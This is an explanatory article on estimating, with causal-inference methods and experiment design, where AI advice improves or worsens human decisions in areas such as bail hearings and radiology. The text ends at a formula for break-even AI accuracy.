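# Estimating where AI assistance helps or harms human decisions, case by case

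## What it means for AI assistance to help on some cases and harm on others

In many organisations, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists read scans alongside software findings, recruiters see scores for applicants, and some judges receive a computed recommendation before a bail hearing. Evaluations usually report one number, the difference in accuracy between people who see the advice and people who do not. That difference can be near zero even when the advice corrects many decisions, if it also causes nearly as many errors. Deciding where to show the advice therefore requires separate estimates of its effect for different kinds of case. The methods for making these estimates come mostly from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under another course of action.

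At bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, a judge decides whether an arrested person may leave on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or must post cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which the judge received, for a random subset of hearings, a recommendation calculated mainly from the person's age and criminal history. The paper counts a decision as correct when it matches how the person would behave on release. Suppose a defendant would return to court and commit no crime, and the judge would set a signature bond without the recommendation but would follow a recommendation of cash bail. The recommendation then turns a correct decision into an error. The same recommendation may prevent an error for another defendant, who would miss the court date.

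### Potential outcomes, average effects and conditional effects

A case is an item that a person must decide on, and the decision-maker is the person who makes the final decision. For each case i, Dᵢ(1) is the decision they would make if they saw the AI's advice, and Dᵢ(0) is the decision they would make without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes because each describes what would happen under a given condition, whether or not that condition occurs.

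To get from decisions to decision quality, compare each with the reference answer, meaning the answer that evaluators accept as correct, such as an expert panel's reading or a later event. Let Cᵢ(1) equal 1 if the assisted decision matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, and define Cᵢ(0) in the same way for the unassisted decision. The effect of the advice on case i is then

τᵢ = Cᵢ(1) − Cᵢ(0).

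The effect of AI advice on a decision's correctness is +1 if the advice helps and −1 if it harms. It is 0 if the decision is right both with and without the advice, or wrong both with and without it.

The average effect is the mean of τᵢ over all cases, τ = E[C(1) − C(0)]. A researcher who assigns cases at random to an assisted arm, where the advice appears, or an unassisted arm, where it stays hidden, can estimate τ by subtracting one arm's accuracy from the other's. The conditional effect is the same mean among cases or people that share stated features x:

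τ(x) = E[C(1) − C(0) | X = x].

Random assignment makes this estimable too, as long as both arms contain cases with those features.

The average effect is the weighted mean of the conditional effects, so it can differ in sign from some of them. For example, AI advice might raise a hospital's accuracy in reading scans from 80% to 82% overall. Four-fifths of the scans are routine, and the advice raises accuracy on these by 5 points, from 82% to 87%. The rest come from an older machine whose scans the AI reads badly, and the advice lowers accuracy on these by 10 points, from 72% to 62%.

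### What the averages look like

Most of the published evidence concerns averages. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how people performed alone, how the AI performed alone, and how the two performed together. The paper measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two mean scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

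Results varied a great deal around these figures, and sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone. The clearest pattern was that people and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Even when the AI was better, people did better with its advice than without it (g = 0.74).

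One group of experiments in the sample changed the task but kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same. The AI scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people scored 55% and the two together scored 69%. The AI also scored 73% at classifying birds in photographs, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't test it, because the two tasks differ in more than how good people are at them.

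A successor study, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found much the same with newer systems. It used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, and by late October 2026 had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Gains over people alone were again larger where the AI alone outperformed them. The researchers call their analyses of factors like this one exploratory and did not correct them for the number of comparisons.

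The averages also vary with whether participants could learn from feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Compared with the better of the human or AI alone, people working with AI averaged g = 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though the interval for the difference (−0.01 to 0.69) just includes zero. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained its advice, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap.

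### Why the effect on a single decision stays out of reach

All of these figures start from a mean score over the cases in an arm. To count the individual decisions that the advice harmed, a researcher would need both Cᵢ(1) and Cᵢ(0) for the same case, but only one can be observed, because the judge either saw the recommendation for that defendant or did not. A larger trial does not solve this, because each additional defendant is also missing one of the two values. Showing the same person the same case again does not really supply the missing value, because the person has already thought about the case once.

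*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) illustrates the consequence with a website test in which half of the users click, whether they see the old version of a page or the new one. The change may affect nobody, or it may cause every user who would not have clicked to click and stop every user who would have. The data look the same in both cases, so an average effect of zero is no evidence that a change is harmless.

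So "case by case" has to mean "for cases of this kind", because an experiment can estimate the conditional effect τ(x) but not the individual effect τᵢ. Using finer groups narrows the gap between the two but does not close it. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drug that saves 80% of patients in one group and kills the other 20%, while in a second group it saves 60% and leaves the rest unaffected. The conditional effect is 0.6 in both groups, yet few doctors would regard the two prescriptions as equivalent.

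### Bounds on the shares helped and harmed

The two accuracies still say something about individual decisions. Return to the hospital with 80% accuracy unassisted and 82% assisted. Every case belongs to one of four types: right either way (share a), helped (b), harmed (h) or wrong either way (w). The experiment gives

a + h = 0.80, because these are the cases that come out right without the advice;

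a + b = 0.82, because these come out right with it;

a + b + h + w = 1.

The three equations limit the four unknowns without determining them. Subtracting the first from the second gives b − h = 0.02, so the share helped exceeds the share harmed by two percentage points. Decisions made with the advice are wrong in 18% of cases, including every harmed case, so h + w = 0.18 and h lies between 0 and 18%. Since b is two points higher than h, it lies between 2% and 20%. The table shows three populations that would all produce the same experimental result.

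| Type of case | Least possible harm | Correctness in the two arms unrelated | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right either way | 80% | 65.6% | 62% |
| Helped | 2% | 16.4% | 20% |
| Harmed | 0% | 14.4% | 18% |
| Wrong either way | 18% | 3.6% | 0% |

In general, with μ₀ for unassisted and μ₁ for assisted accuracy,

max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) ≤ h ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁).

Kallus shows that these bounds are sharp, as do Wu and colleagues, meaning that no tighter bounds can be derived from the two accuracies alone. More data would make the estimates of 80% and 82% more precise but would barely change the width of the interval.

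Observed features can narrow the range. In the hospital example, accuracy falls by 10 points on scans from the older machine, so the advice must harm decisions on at least 10% of those scans, which is 2% of all scans. The lower bound on harm rises from 0 to 2%, and the lower bound on help from 2% to 4%. The upper bound on harm does not change. It falls only if some group of scans is so difficult that people are right without the advice less often than they are wrong with it. If a tenth of the scans were this difficult, with accuracy of 20% without the advice and 30% with it, the advice could harm decisions on at most 20% of them, because people already got the other 80% wrong. The upper bound on harm across all scans would then drop from 18% to 13%.

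An assumption about how the two potential outcomes move together narrows the interval further. If ρ is the correlation between C(0) and C(1), then

h = μ₀(1 − μ₁) − ρ√[μ₀(1 − μ₀)μ₁(1 − μ₁)].

Wu and colleagues consider a positive correlation a mild assumption in many medical settings, because a patient's underlying health influences the result under either treatment. Case difficulty plays the same role here, since an easy scan is easy with or without advice. Ruling out a negative correlation caps the share harmed at 0.80 × 0.18 = 14.4%, and a correlation of 0.5 would put it at about 6.7%. No experiment of this design can check the assumption, which is least safe where the AI is strong on the cases people find hard and weak on those they find easy. Someone who always followed such a system would be right on the cases they would otherwise get wrong and wrong on those they would otherwise get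 right, which makes the correlation negative.

Some systems leave less room for doubt because they restrict what the person can do. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study software that requires an expert to choose from a short list of possible answers. They assume that shortening a list never turns a correct choice into a wrong one if the list still contains the true answer. Under this assumption, harm occurs only when the list omits the true answer and the expert would have been right alone, and researchers can count such cases from experts' solo answers. This assumption also cannot be tested. A weaker version, that shortening such a list never lowers the probability of success, can be tested by experiment, but it gives only a range for the harm. Both versions are less plausible for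 ordinary advice, which people may ignore or misread.

### A lower bound on the share of people who benefit

The same reasoning applies to people. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom played a stock-ordering game on three sets of product data, with a different form of assistance for each, assigned at random. Scores were on a scale where 1 means capturing all demand with no leftover stock. When participants saw the order suggested by a conventional inventory algorithm and made the final choice, they averaged 0.466. When they also saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning, they averaged 0.534. The language model working from the algorithm's suggestion without a human averaged 0.482.

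A higher average does not establish that anyone became better than both alternatives. Weak players might copy the model while strong players ignore it. Baek and colleagues therefore set a demanding standard: a person benefits only if their score with the model exceeds both their own score without it and the model's score alone. No participant played the same data in both conditions, so the comparison runs between groups. Choose any score t. Suppose 70% of people would get no further than t by the better of the two solo routes, while only 30% remain at or below t with the model's help. At least 40% must then have crossed the line. The largest such gap over all values of t is a lower bound on the share who benefit:

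P(benefit) ≥ max over t of [Fₐ(t) − F_b(t)],

where Fₐ(t) is the share at or below t on the better solo route and F_b(t) the share at or below t with the model. For decisions that are simply right or wrong, the formula returns the 2% minimum for the share helped in the hospital example.

The estimated bounds for the three data sets were 60.5% (95% interval 36.0 to 80.5), 30.2% (12.0 to 58.0) and 35.9% (15.6 to 66.0). The first is strong evidence that many people benefited. The other two warrant more caution, because the largest gap between two small samples is nearly always above zero, even when both come from the same population. With 187 plays across nine combinations of data set and assistance, each group had about 21 people, and chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 17 points if no scores tied. The bounds are also relative to a baseline in which people worked "alone", meaning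 without the language model but still with the conventional algorithm's suggestion.

A lower bound on the share of people who benefit also does not rule out losses for others. On the second data set, the point estimate was that at least 30% of people benefited, but the estimated mean difference from the better solo route was −0.012, with an interval that included zero.

### Three kinds of stratum

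Because researchers can't estimate individual effects, they have to choose strata, which are groups of cases or people, and estimate a separate effect for each. How a stratum can be used depends on when someone can tell that a case belongs to it.

Some strata are defined by features known before the decision, such as the machine that took the scan, the charge against the defendant or the decision-maker's experience. The AI's recommendation and stated confidence also count, since the system can compute both before anyone sees them. An assistance rule, which determines when to show the advice, can use these features directly.

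*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts cases into eight combinations, by whether the person's own judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were each right or wrong. It uses "detrimental over-reliance" for a correct first judgment followed by wrong advice and a wrong final decision, and "beneficial over-reliance" for a wrong first judgment that the person changes to a right decision after correct advice. Such a table, like separate effects for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, can explain where an average effect comes from. It cannot serve as a rule for when to use the AI, because a hospital learns whether the advice was right only when the reference answer arrives, and by then it has the diagnosis.

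Researchers never observe how a person would have answered the same case in the other arm of the experiment. Harmed cases are defined by the answers in both arms, and so are yielding cases, in which the person would give a different answer from the AI's if it were hidden but adopt the AI's answer if it were shown. Some experiments ask for a first answer before revealing the advice and treat it as the unassisted decision. This works only if committing to an answer does not change how people respond to what follows, and Baek and colleagues note that it does not suit tasks like theirs, in which early choices alter later ones.

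An assistance rule can still use features that predict strata of the last two kinds. For example, low confidence may indicate that the AI is likely to be wrong, but the rule should depend on the conditional effect of the advice among low-confidence cases. People may already discount hesitant advice, in which case an AI that is often wrong there does little damage. If showing the advice lowers accuracy in that group by 10 points, hiding it would raise accuracy by the same amount, but would also withhold it from any cases in the group that it would have helped.

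## Designing an experiment that can reveal where the AI helps

To learn how advice affects decisions in low-confidence cases, a researcher needs the AI's confidence on every case, including those where the advice was hidden, and a way to score each decision. Both are hard to add after the trial.

A radiology experiment illustrates most of these design choices. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital system. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw predictions from an AI called CheXpert, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and for most findings they also gave a yes-or-no recommendation on treatment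 or follow-up.

Showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not significantly improve their performance on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. Their performance improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and worsened when it gave an intermediate probability.

### The outcome measure

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that match the reference answer. When people state a probability, accuracy requires a cut-off, usually 50%, and ignores how far the probability is from it. Probability error keeps that information by measuring the distance between the stated probability and the reference answer, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent.

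Accuracy and probability error can rank strata differently. Suppose advice moves a radiologist's estimated probability of a fracture from 45% to 55% when the fracture is present. This corrects a wrong answer, but reduces the probability error only from 0.55 to 0.45. If advice instead lowers the estimated probability of disease in a healthy lung from 40% to 10%, accuracy is unchanged and the error falls by 0.30. Borderline cases can therefore show the larger gain in accuracy while easy cases show the larger reduction in error.

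Radiologists can also lower their average probability error by overstating their confidence. If a finding is present in 70% of cases that look a certain way, a radiologist who answers 70% has an average error of 0.42, but one who answers 100% has an average error of 0.30. Squaring the error removes this incentive, because answering 70% then gives an average of 0.21 and answering 100% gives 0.30. Agarwal and colleagues reported the unsquared error but based the radiologists' accuracy bonuses on the squared one. They also found the same qualitative pattern of effects after adjusting each radiologist's probabilities to match how often findings were present.

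A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. CheXpert scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' unassisted answers scored 0.88.

AUROC depends only on the order of the answers. If advice raised every stated probability by ten points, AUROC would stay the same even if dozens of patients crossed the threshold for follow-up. It is also awkward for comparing strata. It is undefined for a single case, or for a stratum in which every patient has the disease. The overall AUROC is not a weighted mean of the strata's AUROCs, because it also compares cases from different strata. Advice could therefore improve the ranking within every stratum and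 still worsen it overall.

Cost-weighted error allows for mistakes that differ in seriousness. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist recommends follow-up when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed finding,

where p is the probability that the finding is present. If a miss is four times as costly as a false alarm, the cut-off is 20%.

In a hypothetical set of 100 scans from one machine, radiologists working without advice miss 4 diseased patients and raise 5 false alarms. With advice, they miss 2 and raise 10. Accuracy falls from 91% to 88%, so the advice appears to be harmful on this machine. But if a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the weighted error total falls from 45 to 30, which means the advice helps.

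The choice also affects the accuracy figures for the radiology experiment. Agarwal and colleagues report that 70% of follow-up recommendations on two broad findings were correct. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied a 50% cut-off to the slider answers on 15 findings and obtained an unassisted accuracy of 90%. The two figures cover different findings as well as different decisions.

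Martin found that radiologists who were less accurate without the AI gained more from it, by 0.34 percentage points for each standard deviation of accuracy, though this fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the figure was 0.69 points (p = 0.005). Martin contrasts this with an earlier analysis of 140 of the radiologists by Yu and colleagues, in which performance, measured by probability error and AUROC, did not consistently predict who gained. The choice of measure may not fully explain the difference, because when Martin applied the accuracy measure to a list of 140 radiologists supplied with the earlier study's code, the association was weaker and not significant.

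A researcher who chooses the measure after seeing the results can influence which people and cases appear to benefit. It is safer to name one primary measure in advance, preferably the one closest to the decision's consequences, and report the others beside it.

### The reference answer

All these measures treat the reference answer as correct. Most chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to read all 324 cases, and counted a finding as present if the average probability they gave it exceeded 50%.

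Suppose a reference answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong in a share e of cases, purely at random. A decision-maker whose true accuracy is a will then have a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e),

because a wrong decision matches a wrong reference answer. Any difference between the arms shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With e = 5%, a true gain of 10 points appears as 9.

Errors in the reference answers do much more damage once the researcher separates AI-right from AI-wrong cases. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the reference answer 95% of the time, with independent errors. The two disagree on 14% of all cases, made up of 9.5% where the AI is wrong and 4.5% where the reference answer is wrong. The AI was therefore right in nearly a third of the cases labelled AI-wrong, and the study counts people who followed it in those cases as misled. This share grows as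 the AI becomes more accurate.

When the AI and the reference answer share an error, a person who follows the AI into that mistake is scored as correct. Shared errors can arise when developers train the AI on labels from the same source that the evaluation uses.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same decisions against two sets of reference answers. Fifty-one high-school students with no medical training judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI trained on a public repository's labels. Against the repository's labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two residents then graded the X-rays without seeing those labels or the AI's output, and placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. Against their grades for the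 other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

Most of this change came from dropping the doubtful images. On the 27 that remained, the estimate was similarly small when using the repository's own labels. On the 23 doubtful ones, by the repository's labels, students changed 116 wrong answers to right ones and 26 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer. They may have learned something about the knees from the AI, or may only have moved toward the repository's way of settling doubtful cases. When Baltay and colleagues counted all the doubtful images as healthy, the AI's effect was close to zero, and when they counted them all as diseased, it was small and not significant.

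The strata also changed, because the panel reclassified five images from healthy to diseased. The AI had predicted disease on three of these, so 101 decisions that agreed with it changed from "over-reliance" to "appropriate reliance". It had predicted no disease on the other two, so 51 decisions changed in the opposite direction. Differences between people also depended on the labels used. Extraverted students were less accurate by the repository's labels, but not by the panel's.

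The panel members' independent grades agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the panel is not obviously the better judge. The study shows that the results depend on the reference answer, but not which reference answer is right.

Researchers can limit the problem by keeping the panel unaware of the AI's output, storing each member's reading, and repeating the analysis without the cases on which the panel was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis without those cases, and also with a lower cut-off, with the average left as a probability, and with a reference answer built from the participants' own readings. Their qualitative results held each time. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the public release of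 the experiment's data as Collab-CXR, which includes each panel member's readings so others can test other definitions of the reference answer.

### Silent logging

To compare cases where the AI is right across arms, experimenters need the AI's answer in both arms. In the unassisted arm, they must use silent logging, which means running the system in the background and storing what it would have advised. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that this makes the recommendation a known feature of every case, whether or not the person saw it.

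Return to the hospital where accuracy is 80% without advice and 82% with it, and suppose the results split as follows.

| | AI right (90% of cases) | AI wrong (10% of cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy | 84% | 44% | 80% |
| Assisted accuracy | 88% | 28% | 82% |
| Effect in points | +4 | −16 | +2 |

Without the log, the researcher would know both assisted figures but only the overall 80% for the unassisted arm. Comparing each assisted figure with that 80% would suggest that correct advice adds 8 points and wrong advice subtracts 52. Most of the 52-point drop comes from the difficulty of the cases, because cases the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too.

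The log should include the AI's answer, its confidence and the system's version, since an update halfway through the trial would change which cases the AI gets right. If the images are stored, researchers can run the AI afterwards, provided they use the same version and inputs. Collab-CXR lists the AI's probability for each finding it predicts, alongside both assisted and unassisted readings. In some experiments, researchers plant errors in the AI's advice to control which cases fall into each stratum.

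A chatbot's answers are harder to log because they depend on what the person asks. A researcher can store the chatbot's reply to a standard question, but the case is then classified by an answer the person might never have received. Wang and Baiocchi confine their methods to systems that give one recommendation per case and stay fixed during the trial.

### What to randomise

Researchers can randomly assign people, cases or both. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Researchers randomised decision-makers in 69% of the trials, individual decisions in 19%, and whole groups of decision-makers in 4%. In the other 8%, they randomised nothing, and everyone did the task first without the AI and then with it. This was a rapid review in which an AI tool searched the literature and extracted the details, and Wang corrected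 them by hand.

Four designs account for nearly all of these trials.

| Design | How it works | Advantage for estimating separate effects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Each person works either always with the AI or always without it | Unassisted decisions come from people with no exposure to the AI | Differences in skill between people add noise |
| Crossover | Each person works in both conditions, in random order | Each person provides their own comparison | The first condition may affect the second |
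| Interleaved | Chance decides, case by case, whether the advice appears | Assisted and unassisted cases are alike within each person's workload | People may adapt to the mixture |
| Answer first, then see the AI | Each person answers, sees the advice and may revise | Both answers concern the same case | The advice comes with a second look |

Parallel designs, in which each participant works either with or without the AI, suit large pools of participants but cannot estimate the AI's effect on any one person. They were also impractical for Agarwal and colleagues because radiologists are expensive and differ widely in skill, so only a very large effect would have stood out from the differences between people. The experiment instead used three designs in which every radiologist worked both ways.

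In the separate-cases design (Design 1 in Collab-CXR), 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each of the four combinations of with or without AI and with or without clinical history. The order of the conditions was random. This design can estimate effects by type of case or by the AI's confidence, but it can't compare a radiologist's readings of the same case with and without AI, because no radiologist saw the same patient twice.

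The washout design (Design 2) can reveal where the AI helps. Thirty-three radiologists from a Vietnamese healthcare group read the same 60 cases in four sessions, with a different combination of information each time. The sessions were at least two weeks apart to let memories of the cases fade. Radiologists' answers moved toward the AI's prediction when it appeared in the current session, but not when it had appeared only in an earlier one, which suggests that the gap worked.

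In the second-look design (Design 3), 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then read all 50 again with it. The change between the two readings has two parts:

assisted second reading − unassisted first reading = (assisted second − unassisted second) + (unassisted second − unassisted first).

The first bracket is the effect of the AI and the second is the effect of looking again. Nobody read the cases a second time without the AI, so the design cannot separate the two effects. A radiologist who overlooks a small nodule might notice it the second time without any help, but in this comparison the improvement would look like an effect of the AI. A control group that looked twice without the AI would solve this.

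Agarwal and colleagues used the other two designs to check whether practice mattered, and found that radiologists became faster over the experiment but no more accurate. This is reassuring about the average but less so about particular strata, since a second look at the same image probably helps most with findings that are easy to miss.

Martin's results for the three experimental designs give some reason for care here. Across all three, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. When each design was analyzed separately, this association was significant only in the second-look design, at 0.81 percentage points per standard deviation, compared with 0.48 with separate cases and 0.15 with a washout. The estimates are imprecise, and the differences between designs may be due to chance. But people who know when they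 are likely to be wrong may also make better use of a second look.

Baltay and colleagues combined two of the approaches. Their students worked in two sessions 28 days apart, with and without the AI in random order, and in the AI session they gave a first answer before seeing the advice. By the repository's labels, these first answers were 60.4% accurate, the same as the answers in the session without the AI, so the extra steps in the AI session did not change students' unaided accuracy. This comparison does not show whether committing to an answer first changed how willing they were to take the advice. The design also had a practical drawback, as 17 of the 68 students missed the second session.

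In any design, the readings provide less information than the same number of independent readings would. The main analysis by Agarwal and colleagues has 41,920 observations, but they come from 227 radiologists and 324 patients. Mistakes tend to be similar when they are made by the same radiologist or on the same patient. The standard errors must account for both kinds of similarity, as they do in that analysis.

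Randomising by case has a further weakness in hospitals, where patients share staff. *Negative Spillover* (Mann, 2023) discusses a trial in an intensive care unit that gave some patients an additional AI alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Deaths in hospital were more than 50% lower among these patients. If the alarms drew nurses and doctors away from the control patients, part of that difference came from worse care in the control group, and would disappear if every patient had the alarm. Mann does not claim to know that this happened. Randomising whole units with their own staff would address the problem. Where that is too expensive, the new alarm can be set to sound as often per patient as the old one.

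### How earlier advice changes later decisions

As people see more of the AI's advice, they may come to trust it, tire of it or learn where it fails, so its effect on the hundredth case may differ from its effect on the first. In all 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, some participants used the AI more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined such changes.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects for the decision at time t. Each compares two histories of exposure.

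| Effect | Compare accuracy at time t when the AI's advice was... | ...with accuracy at time t when it was... |
|---|---|---|
| Global | shown every time, including now | never shown |
| Immediate | shown now for the first time | never shown |
| Habituation | shown every time, including now | shown now for the first time |
| Skilling | shown every time until now, then hidden | never shown |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A positive immediate effect with negative habituation means the advice helps at first but the benefit fades, perhaps because people stop checking or reading it. The opposite combination suggests people need practice, which training could provide before they use the system on real cases. A negative skilling effect means people have become worse at deciding alone.

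In crossover and interleaved designs, many of the unassisted decisions come from people who have already used the AI. If using it has changed their own judgment (the skilling effect), the baseline no longer reflects how they would have decided had they never used it.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to estimate all four effects. It randomises people to always have the AI, never have it, start at different times or stop at different times. With three periods, there are six groups.

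| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – |
| Start in period 2 | – | AI | AI |
| Start in period 3 | – | – | AI |
| Stop in period 2 | AI | – | – |
| Stop in period 3 | AI | AI | – |

In period 3, the difference between the "always" and "never" groups estimates the global effect. "Start in period 3" minus "never" estimates the immediate effect, "always" minus "start in period 3" estimates habituation, and "stop in period 3" minus "never" estimates skilling. In period 2, the "stop in period 3" group still counts as always assisted and the "start in period 3" group as never assisted. Wang and Baiocchi also derive group sizes that minimize the worst-case total error of the four estimates.

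The interleaved design cannot separate the four effects without further assumptions, and its estimate of the global effect can be wrong. For example, in a simplified version of one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, the AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases. People working alone give the same answer as the AI 60% of the time, whether or not it is right. Seeing the AI's advice raises that rate by 10 percentage points, plus up to 20 more as trust grows. This additional increase is proportional to the share of earlier cases on which they saw the advice.

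Someone who always sees the AI's advice ends up agreeing with it 90% of the time. In an interleaved trial that shows the advice on half the cases, agreement on those cases reaches only 80%, so the trial gives a wrong estimate of what happens when the advice is shown on every case.

| Effect on accuracy, in points | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on every case | +30 | −30 | +18 |
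| Advice on half the cases, interleaved | +20 | −20 | +12 |

The overall estimate is 6 points too low. The estimates for the two strata are each off by 10, but these errors partly cancel in the average. The trial understates the harm that wrong advice would do once people trust the AI fully.

The bias from interleaving cases with and without AI depends on how people's trust in the AI changes. If people learn to follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, interleaving gives them less practice and understates what full use would achieve. If they lose patience each time the AI errs, interleaving exposes them to fewer errors and overstates the benefit. In this second model, the long-run bias is greatest for an AI that is right 75% of the time. The bias is smaller for a nearly perfect AI because people see few errors, and for an AI that is right half the time because agreeing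 with it neither raises nor lowers accuracy.

The stepped double wedge avoids the bias, but its estimates are noisier because it spreads people over many groups and discards some of their decisions, such as those in period 3 by people who started in period 2. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing trust, its estimate of the global effect had a smaller typical error than the interleaved design's only above about 175 decision-makers when trust grew strongly, and above about 3,700 when it grew weakly. The median trial in their review had 89. For a trial of that size, interleaving may be the better choice if only the global effect matters and trust changes slowly. A parallel design also avoids the bias and uses everyone to estimate the global effect, but it provides no estimate of the other three effects.

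### How the assignment of cases to people changes the result

The experimenter chooses how much advice each person sees. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show that two trials can provide recommendations on exactly the same cases and still measure different effects, because they distribute the cases differently among judges.

Suppose two identical judges are more likely to follow a bail recommendation the more often they see one. When a recommendation differs from their own view, they follow it with probability 0.3 + 0.4s, where s is the share of their cases that come with a recommendation. Following every recommendation would raise the use of cash bail by 20 percentage points. If each judge sees recommendations on half of their cases, they follow 50% of those they disagree with, and the measured effect on cash bail is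 10 points. If one judge sees recommendations on every case and the other on none, the first follows 70% of those they disagree with, and the measured effect is 14 points.

In general, the gap between the two results is aρ/2, where a is the sensitivity to exposure (0.4 here) and ρ is the effect of following every recommendation (0.2). If judges can act on only a limited number of warnings, and respond less as more defendants receive a high-risk score, the sign reverses and splitting the recommendations evenly gives the larger estimate.

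The value of ρ in the formula differs between groups of defendants because judges disagree with the recommendation more often for some groups than for others. The same design can therefore distort the estimate badly for one group and hardly at all for another. Raji and Liu simulated this with data from the Dane County trial, in which a single judge saw the risk score on even-numbered cases. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but very little for white men, depending on how they divided the cases among simulated judges. These judges behave as the model assumes, so the figures measure how sensitive the estimates could be, not how wrong the original estimates were.

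The researchers who ran that trial tested whether the recommendation on one case affected decisions on later ones, and found no evidence that it did. Raji and Liu object that the test only changed the order of the recommendations. It kept the share of cases with a recommendation the same, so it could not detect whether that share affects decisions.

A trial with many judges can randomise both judges and cases. Each judge is randomly assigned a share of cases that will carry advice, say none, half or all, and those cases are then picked at random from the judge's list. Two judges are not enough, because if one received all the recommendations and the other none, the comparison would mix the effect of the advice with differences between the judges. With many judges, comparing the groups shows how the response changes with exposure to advice, while comparing assisted and unassisted cases within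 the half-assisted group gives the effect of advice at that level of exposure.

Which level matters depends on how the organisation plans to use the AI. Someone deciding whether to show advice on every case needs the global effect. If the organisation plans to use a rule that shows advice on 40% of cases, people's exposure to advice will be different, and the most relevant trial would include people who see advice on about 40% of their cases, selected by that rule.

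## Effects when the AI is right and when it is wrong

In the hospital example, the advice raised accuracy by 4 points when the AI was right, lowered it by 16 points when the AI was wrong, and raised it by 2 points overall. A short identity links these three numbers and gives the accuracy an AI needs for its advice to do more good than harm.

### The identity and the break-even accuracy

Let A equal 1 if the AI's answer on a case matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, and let p be the share of cases on which the AI is right. The effect of the advice in each stratum is

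τ_right = E[C(1) − C(0) | A = 1]

τ_wrong = E[C(1) − C(0) | A = 0].

The average effect is the weighted mean of the two:

τ = p × τ_right + (1 − p) × τ_wrong.

For the hospital, this is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−16) = 3.6 − 1.6 = 2 points.

Advice usually helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong. Let G be the gain on AI-right cases and L the loss on AI-wrong cases, both written as positive numbers. They cancel when p × G = (1 − p) × L, so the break-even accuracy is

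p* = L / (G + L).

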